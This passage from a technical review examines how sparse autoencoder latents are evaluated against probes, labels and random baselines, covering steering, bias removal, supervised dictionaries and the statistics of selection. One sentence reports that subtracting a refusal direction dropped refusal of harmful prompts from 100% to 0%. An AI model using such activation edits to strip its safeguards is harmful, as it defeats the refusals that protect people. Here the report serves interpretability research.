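$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct firings, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a fixed share that the researchers choose. In the basketball example, extra off-topic texts lowered ordinary F1, but the corrected score stays the same because each false alarm in the larger set gets a tenth of the weight. The researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false alarms very heavily and so favours latents that fire throughout a post on the topic.

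They required at least 50 posts per tag, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They then steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B by clamping each latent at a strength set separately for each pair. They had developed the method on layer 32 and reserved layer 17 as a check.

On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on this model. This is far above the original SAE scores but still below prompting. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jørgensen and Hansen could not get the latents to steer well.

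It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from better latents. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the automatic descriptions, so the tags were probably easier concepts. The researchers also kept the tags that best matched a latent, whereas AxBench's concepts were fixed in advance. The simple baselines in the paper's title come from AxBench and use its concepts and layers. A difference in means computed from the same Stack Exchange posts would have been a fairer comparison.

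Some evidence suggests that the choice of latents mattered. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original automatic descriptions. They also did better without the output score, which added only a modest improvement. In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents by how well they detected a concept didn't help. A latent that fires throughout a long post may be more likely to represent a topic than one with a high peak on a short synthetic text, but nobody has tested this directly.

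### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Some tests remove a concept instead of adding one, as steering does, and then use a probe to check the result. The profession classifier that Marks mentioned in the discussion of the DeepMind study comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In that paper, he and his colleagues switched off the gender latents with a method they called SHIFT.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two sets of biographies used in this test. In the ambiguous set, all professors are men and all nurses are women, so a classifier can learn gender instead of profession. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that relied entirely on gender would get the profession right half the time.

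*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that after SHIFT, the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set was 88.5% for profession and 54.0% for gender. A gender accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender, so the ablation removed most of the bias. With an SAE specialised in rarer concepts, profession accuracy rose by a further 1.7%. CircuitLasso, a newer method, got similar results on three language models with fewer latents and much less computing time.

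Karvonen and colleagues built two of the measures in SAEBench on this idea. For spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier on biased data, ablate the latents most closely tied to the unwanted cue, and calculate how much of the possible improvement this achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A$ is accuracy on balanced data, and the ideal classifier is trained without the bias. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the ideal one 95% and the ablated one 81%, then $S$ is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.60.

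Targeted probe perturbation uses several classes, such as different professions, with one probe for each. Ablating the latents for "nurse" should lower the nurse probe's accuracy without affecting the other probes. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others. If the nurse probe's accuracy drops by 25 percentage points and the others drop by 3 on average, the score for that class is 22 points.

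SAEBench chooses the latents automatically, using probes trained on labelled data, so it can test hundreds of SAEs. But this loses SHIFT's main advantage, which was needing no examples labelled for gender. Both measures also show only what a probe can still detect. The model might not have used the removed information, or might have another copy of it, as in the experiments on removing probe directions described earlier.

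### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

A low score for an SAE is easier to interpret if researchers know that a better set of directions exists. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda built such a set from labels for a single task in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The labels recorded which name was repeated, which was not, and which came first, and the researchers computed a direction for each possible value of these labels.

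This supervised dictionary approximated the activations well and let the researchers change the model's answer by replacing one direction with another. The SAEs they trained had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model. Since the supervised directions worked, a sum of directions can express the information the model stores, so the SAEs' weaker control must have another cause.

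The SAEs also went wrong in two ways. A concept with a slightly larger effect on the activation could hide another that affected the model's behavior, and an SAE could split a yes-or-no property into many latents that were harder to interpret.

Wu and colleagues made much larger supervised dictionaries, with a direction for each of about 16,000 concepts from Gemma Scope. They made one using the difference in means and another using ReFT-r1, which learns a direction that detects the concept and, when added to the activations, makes the model more likely to produce text containing it. New concepts can be added without retraining the existing directions, but someone has to name each concept and generate good examples of it first.

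### Contrastive directions and latents for a written score

Two small experiments from 2026 compared labelled directions with SAE latents more directly. Neither has gone through peer review, and both are preliminary.

One study used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers calculated the differences in mean activations between English and Mandarin texts, Python and Haskell code, and male and female versions of a text, using thirty matched prompts per group. They then rotated activations in an early layer towards these labelled directions and towards SAE decoder directions, keeping the activations' length fixed, and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed. The labelled directions had a strong effect at much smaller angles than the SAE decoder directions, which mostly behaved like random ones. The pattern held when the researchers added the directions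 without fixing the length, used other measures of change or started from a later layer.

The researchers take this as evidence that SAEs don't find the directions the model computes with. But the comparison is uneven, because switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly everything the model is about to write, while a single latent may represent something as narrow as a punctuation mark. Such a latent could be correct and still have a small effect. Comparing the language direction with a weighted sum of the latents that make it up would be more informative.

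The other experiment did something similar for personality. Its author fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on prompts that gave a numerical score for each of five personality traits, followed by answers written to match. Several latents correlated at around 0.9 with the neuroticism score in the prompt, but amplifying them had little reliable effect on the answers. Steering with the difference in mean activations between anxious and calm prompts did change how neurotic the answers sounded, and so did steering with weighted sums of that difference's 8, 32 or 128 largest SAE components.

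The author compared the latents' decoder directions with this steering direction. The steering direction's 32 largest components included 11 of the latents that responded to anxious language and none of the latents that tracked the number. The overlap with the anxious-language latents is partly a result of the method, because the author used the same kind of contrast to choose those latents and to calculate the steering direction.

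A simpler explanation for why the number latents failed to steer is that the number itself didn't affect how neurotic the model's answers were. In 90 answers that the author generated with different neuroticism scores, the correlation between the written score and the neuroticism of the answer was −0.015. If so, even a latent that faithfully represented the number couldn't be expected to change the trait. Repeating the test on a trait that the model does express according to its score would separate the two explanations.

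The latents that detect a concept sometimes overlap with those that control the related behavior. In a test of refusal, 13 of the latents that detected harmful prompts were among the 32 largest components of the direction that controlled refusal. Subtracting that direction reduced refusal of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusal of harmless ones from 0% to 90%.

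## How much agreement between the methods proves

Agreement like that in the refusal experiment is persuasive, but how much it proves depends on how easily it could have arisen if the latents had nothing to do with the concept. Two methods can agree because of luck, because both respond to something simple in the input, or because researchers used the same labels for both.

### The best of 16,384 useless latents

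A search for a matching latent compares thousands of candidates, so the winner can look good even if none of them is related to the concept. Suppose a labelled set has 20 positive and 20 negative examples, and an SAE has 16,384 latents whose values have no connection to the labels. The AUROC of such a latent is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n_{+}+n_{-}+1}{12\,n_{+}n_{-}}}=\sqrt{\frac{41}{4800}}\approx 0.092$$

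where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the latents are independent, the highest of 16,384 scores will on average be about 3.96 standard deviations above the mean:

$$0.5 + 3.96 \times 0.092 \approx 0.87$$

The exact figure is a little lower, because extreme values of AUROC are rarer than a normal distribution implies. Real SAEs also have fewer effective candidates, since many latents overlap and most are inactive on most texts. For example, a latent that fires on two of the 20 positives and on nothing else has an AUROC of only 0.55. But researchers often also search several layers, SAEs and thresholds, which adds candidates.

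More examples help a great deal. With 200 of each kind, the expected best score falls to 0.61, and with 1,000 of each it falls to 0.55. Dictionary size matters much less. By the same approximation, eight times as many latents would raise the best score on the small set only from 0.87 to 0.91.

Researchers can correct for this by choosing the latent on one set of examples and scoring it on another. A latent unrelated to the concept has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on the new examples, however high it scored on the first set. With 20 new examples that contain the concept and 20 that don't, about one unrelated latent in 20 would still score above 0.65, so a held-out score of 0.65 is weak evidence. A score of 0.87 or higher would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 cases. These odds hold only if the researchers don't pick another latent after seeing the result.

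When there are too few examples to split, researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times. The best latent for the real labels should score clearly higher than the best latents for the shuffled labels. This comparison needs no assumption about ties or overlapping latents, because the shuffled searches use the same latents.

### SAEs with random parts

Testing on held-out data reduces the risk that a feature matches a concept only because of the examples chosen, but the feature's direction could still align with the concept by chance. A random direction is rarely at an exact right angle to the basketball direction, so its scores will differ slightly between basketball texts and others, even on new texts. A dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions may contain a few that are quite useful for detecting basketball texts.

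*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much such agreement can arise by chance. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same activations. The first version kept its decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. The second let each decoder direction move, but its cosine with its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above. The third had a frozen encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

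The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The editing test swaps latent values between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy, one-latent probe | Accuracy, five-latent probe | Editing score |
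|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The SAEs also differed little in how well automatic descriptions predicted when their latents fired. A language model used the descriptions to judge whether a latent fired on a text, and it was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed close to its initial values.

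The researchers conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. The trained SAEs also had a larger lead in other settings, such as layer 19, where a JumpReLU SAE reached 0.81 with one latent and the best baseline reached 0.74. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probes and in 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal.

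The baselines are also less random than they sound. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. The researchers calculate that a random starting direction would practically never have a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but a latent can be useful at a much lower cosine. The two versions with restricted decoders also learned their encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, without restriction. Only the version with a frozen encoder tests random encoder directions, and it had the lowest accuracy with one latent.

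Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The SAE whose encoder was frozen at random directions scored 0.64 and the trained SAE scored 0.72, so the frozen encoder achieved more than half of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. An accuracy of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is the trained SAE's lead of 0.08 over the frozen baseline. Klotz and colleagues make a similar comparison when they subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

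The researchers recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as any new SAE, using several seeds, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs.

### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the normal version, the untrained version, and versions whose weights they had replaced with noise of the same mean and variance.

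For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the latent fired on the words highlighted in a text. On the largest model, the judgements were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained one. Accuracy was close to chance in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it occurred, so not every description scores well on this test.

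A random network can produce interpretable latents because it gives a word similar activations each time the word occurs. In the untrained model, one latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". The description "the word *papers*" is correct for the first latent, even though the network has learned nothing about papers. In the trained model, by contrast, one latent fired on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

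To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an $H$ of 3. Entropy tended to be lower in the random networks. In the trained network it rose from layer to layer, and some latents with high entropy had accurate descriptions, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts.

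The similarity between trained and random networks doesn't hold in the smallest models, where the random versions scored clearly lower. The study covers only one family of language models and uses only one model to write the descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can fail to show a difference between SAEs on trained models and SAEs on random ones, not that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

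The labels affect how hard this baseline is to beat. If vocabulary determines the label, as it did for most concepts in AxBench, an untrained network may already contain a good match. Labels that depend on more than single words or symbols make it easier to see what training added. In the chess and protein studies, latents from the trained models matched such labels much better than latents from untrained or shuffled models.

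Researchers can thus repeat a search with three different things randomised, and each repeat tests a different explanation for a match:

| What is random | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The labels | One of many candidates won by luck |
| The SAE's directions | A large dictionary contains something useful in almost any direction |
| The network's weights | The label follows from words or other simple properties of the input |

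*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes recent calls for falsifiable interpretability claims. A claimed match is easier to falsify if researchers state beforehand which of these baselines it must beat and by how much.

### Two tests with the same errors

Suppose that 20% of proposed matches between latents and concepts are correct. A test passes 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the incorrect ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for SAEs. Out of 1,000 proposals, the following would pass:

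| Tests passed | Correct matches (of 200) | Incorrect matches (of 800) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 162 | 32 | 84% |
| Two tests with partly shared errors | 171 | 96 | 64% |
| Two tests with fully shared errors | 180 | 160 | 53% |

If a single test passes with probability $p$, two tests both pass with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

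where $\rho$ is the correlation between their results among correct matches or among incorrect ones. It is 0 for independent tests and 1 for tests that always give the same result. The third row of the table uses 0.5.

If the two tests make independent errors, the second removes most of the false matches that the first let through. A match that passes one test and fails the other then has only a 12% chance of being correct. If the tests share all their errors, the second passes the same false matches as the first and adds no information.

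When a latent is compared with a probe, the two usually share many of their errors, because both depend on the same activations and often on the same labels. For example, if the basketball texts in the labelled collection are longer than the others, the latent and the probe can agree only because both respond to length.

The probe's success also adds very little evidence because a latent is itself a linear classifier. Once the latent has passed, the probe will almost certainly pass on the same kind of examples, whether or not the latent represents basketball. Finding a successful probe first and then a matching latent is more informative, since a successful probe doesn't guarantee a matching latent. But the match still has to be better than the random baselines.

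Labels can depend on the SAE too. In AxBench, the concepts came from descriptions of latents, so a misleading description would affect both the choice of concept and the examples.

Researchers can make the tests more independent by choosing the latent on one collection and testing it on another, with texts from a different source and labels from different annotators. They can also intervene on the model by switching the latent off. A latent that responds to long texts might pass two detection tests for basketball if the basketball texts in both are longer than the others, but switching it off probably won't stop the model from naming a basketball team. An intervention can fail, for instance because the model stores the concept twice, but such failures have little to do with the lengths of the labelled texts.

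### When the labels determine the latents

Some researchers avoid searching for matching latents by fixing the matches before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did this for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, such as hair colour, posture and setting, and recorded the numbers the generator uses to represent each prompt.

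Each concept has a block of ten latents. The block is zero for every prompt without the concept and has the same learned values for every prompt with it. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct the prompt's numbers, without any sparsity penalty. Because a block's values don't vary between prompts, each concept adds one fixed vector:

$$\hat{x}_i=\sum_{k\in S_i} v_k$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of concepts in prompt $i$, and $v_k$ is the contribution of concept $k$. The method therefore regresses the prompts' numbers on their labels. Each $v_k$ resembles a difference in means, adjusted for the other concepts on the list.

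The block for "blond hair" is active exactly when the prompt has that label, so its F1 score is 1. The score would be the same if someone had assigned the labels to prompts at random. Comparing such an SAE's coverage with an ordinary one's would therefore be meaningless.

The editing results are better evidence, because the labels don't guarantee that an edit will work. El Harzli and colleagues replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair for combinations missing from the training prompts, such as a blond girl with blue eyes on horseback. They inspected more than 50 generated images, and the hair colour had changed in every one. They concede that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

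These edits test whether the vectors can add a concept, but not whether the latents can detect one. The version tested in the paper has no encoder and takes its active latents directly from the labels. The paper also describes a version with an encoder, but it multiplies the encoder's output by a mask of zeros and ones made from the same labels. A fair test of detection would require applying an encoder to new prompts without the mask.

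### Artificial activations with known concepts

Successful edits don't prove that a network itself uses the same set of directions. With artificial activations, researchers choose the directions, so they can check whether a method finds them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents, both in total and active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. For a BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction, although the SAE explained about 67% of the variance.

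In a more realistic version, the most common concepts occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them for common concepts. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still have no latent for a rare concept.

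This test may be harder than what SAEs face in practice in one respect, because the number of active concepts was 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% for an SAE with 160 active latents on Gemma 2 2B. It was easier in another respect, because the concepts occurred independently of each other. The TopK SAE's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where the frozen versions came about as close to the TopK SAE as to the other types.

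*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (ICML 2026) used known concepts to test both probes and SAEs on new combinations, and both failed. The problem arises when a network packs many concepts into fewer dimensions, because a rule that would be linear if each concept had its own dimension may not be linear after the packing.

This can happen, for example, in a network with only two dimensions for three concepts, "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "apple" at (0.71, 0.71), each with a strength of 0 or 1. A probe trained on red things, round things and apples can add the two numbers and classify anything with a sum above 1.2 as an apple. It classifies all the training examples correctly but mistakes a red ball, which lies at (1, 1) and has a sum of 2, for an apple. No linear probe can separate "apple" from the other three points, because it lies inside the triangle they form. A method that tries combinations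 of concepts would succeed, since "red" plus "round" reconstructs the ball exactly and "apple" doesn't.

Methods of this kind, known as sparse coding, search for the best combination separately for every activation. An SAE saves time by using one fixed encoder for all of them, so the encoder seemed a likely cause of the gap. To test this, the researchers kept the SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with a separate search for each activation. This did not close the gap. The decoder directions were substantially wrong, while a baseline with a good set of directions solved the task at every scale tested. The researchers therefore conclude that the main problem is how SAEs learn their directions.

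This fits the results for the cosine encoder, which helped mainly by changing which latents training found.

Probes and SAEs can fail in the same situation, which is the important result for cross-checks. If red things and round things never occur together in the labelled examples, a latent and a probe for "apple" may agree with each other and with the labels, and both may be wrong about the ball. The test examples should therefore include new combinations of familiar concepts. The methods may often do better on real networks than on the artificial ones, as the dense probe's success on unfamiliar prompts in the DeepMind study suggests.

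### Agreement with the wrong concept

A latent for basketball should agree with a probe for basketball, but this means little if the latent agrees just as well with a probe for text length. Psychologists have long faced this problem with questionnaires, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods each and comparing all the correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the two requirements behind this design. Convergent validity requires different measurements of the same concept to correlate strongly, and discriminant validity requires them to correlate more strongly than measurements of different concepts do.

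Suppose researchers choose latents and train probes for "basketball" and "long text" on a collection in which basketball texts happen to be longer. They then compute correlations on a new collection in which topic and length are unrelated. The numbers are invented:

| | Basketball latent | Basketball probe | Basketball labels | Length latent | Length probe | Length labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
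| Basketball latent | – | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Basketball probe | 0.72 | – | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Basketball labels | 0.54 | 0.63 | – | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The basketball latent correlates at 0.72 with the basketball probe, but almost as strongly with the length probe (0.66), and it correlates more strongly with the length labels (0.60) than with the basketball labels (0.54). Calling it a basketball latent would be wrong, despite its agreement with the basketball probe. The basketball probe tracks basketball better, correlating at 0.63 with the basketball labels and 0.50 with the length labels, though it clearly responds to length as well.

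Almost any basketball latent would pass a comparison with "written in French". The most useful comparisons are with closely related concepts, such as handball, and with properties that tend to accompany basketball. If the labels for two concepts are correlated, their latents should be somewhat correlated too.

The design also reveals correlations that come from the method. Two latents for unrelated concepts can rise and fall together because a standard encoder gives higher scores to longer activation vectors. Two probes can do the same because they share negative training examples. With only one method in the table, researchers can't tell these correlations from ones that reflect a real connection between the concepts.

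Some of the tests described earlier check for discrimination. Klotz and colleagues counted how often matched latents switched for attributes that an image edit left unchanged, and targeted probe perturbation compares the drop in accuracy for the targeted profession with the drop for other professions. But most studies of latents and probes report only how well the two agree on the same concept.

Desai and colleagues compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 language models. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, often agreed no more closely than benchmarks for different abilities. In some cases, a shared design, such as the same answer format, produced more agreement than a shared concept. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

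Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove any of them invalid, because their designers may have meant different things by the same word. Similarly, a low correlation between a latent and a concept set for "harmful" might mean that the latent is poor, or that it tracks a reasonable definition of harm that differs from the annotators'.

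### Interpretability scores that disagree

Researchers also score whole SAEs, and these scores should agree if they measure the same quality. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three image models and three image datasets. They computed seven scores for each SAE, including reconstruction quality, the share of active latents and coherence, which measures how much the decoder directions overlap.

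Two of the scores were meant to measure interpretability more directly. The monosemanticity score is high if the images that activate a latent resemble each other. The description score adapts a test from language models:

1. Cut each image into a 4×4 grid and have a model write a caption for every square.
2. Show a language model the captions and the latent's activity for five images, and ask it to name the concept.
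3. Have it use this name to predict the activity in the squares of ten other images.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Only three of the 21 pairs of scores had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and two of those had the wrong sign. For example, SAEs with fewer active latents had more overlapping directions, although the linear representation hypothesis suggests they should have less overlap.

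Even the best SAE differed between the two interpretability scores. The SAE with the highest description score (0.43) had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores in the study (0.001), and the SAE with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had a description score of only 0.16.

A small survey offers some support for the description score. On 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and the survey covered only two latents. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the language model depends on their content. A low score could still come from a vague caption or a weak language model rather than from the SAE.

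A more serious limitation is that two of the three types of SAE were much denser than those researchers use on language models. About half of all latents were active at a time in one type, and about a fifth in the other. The share of active latents hardly varied within each type, so correlations involving it mostly compare three types of SAE rather than 27 separate cases. Repeating the study with only properly sparse SAEs would show whether the scores also disagree about good SAEs or mainly about poor ones.
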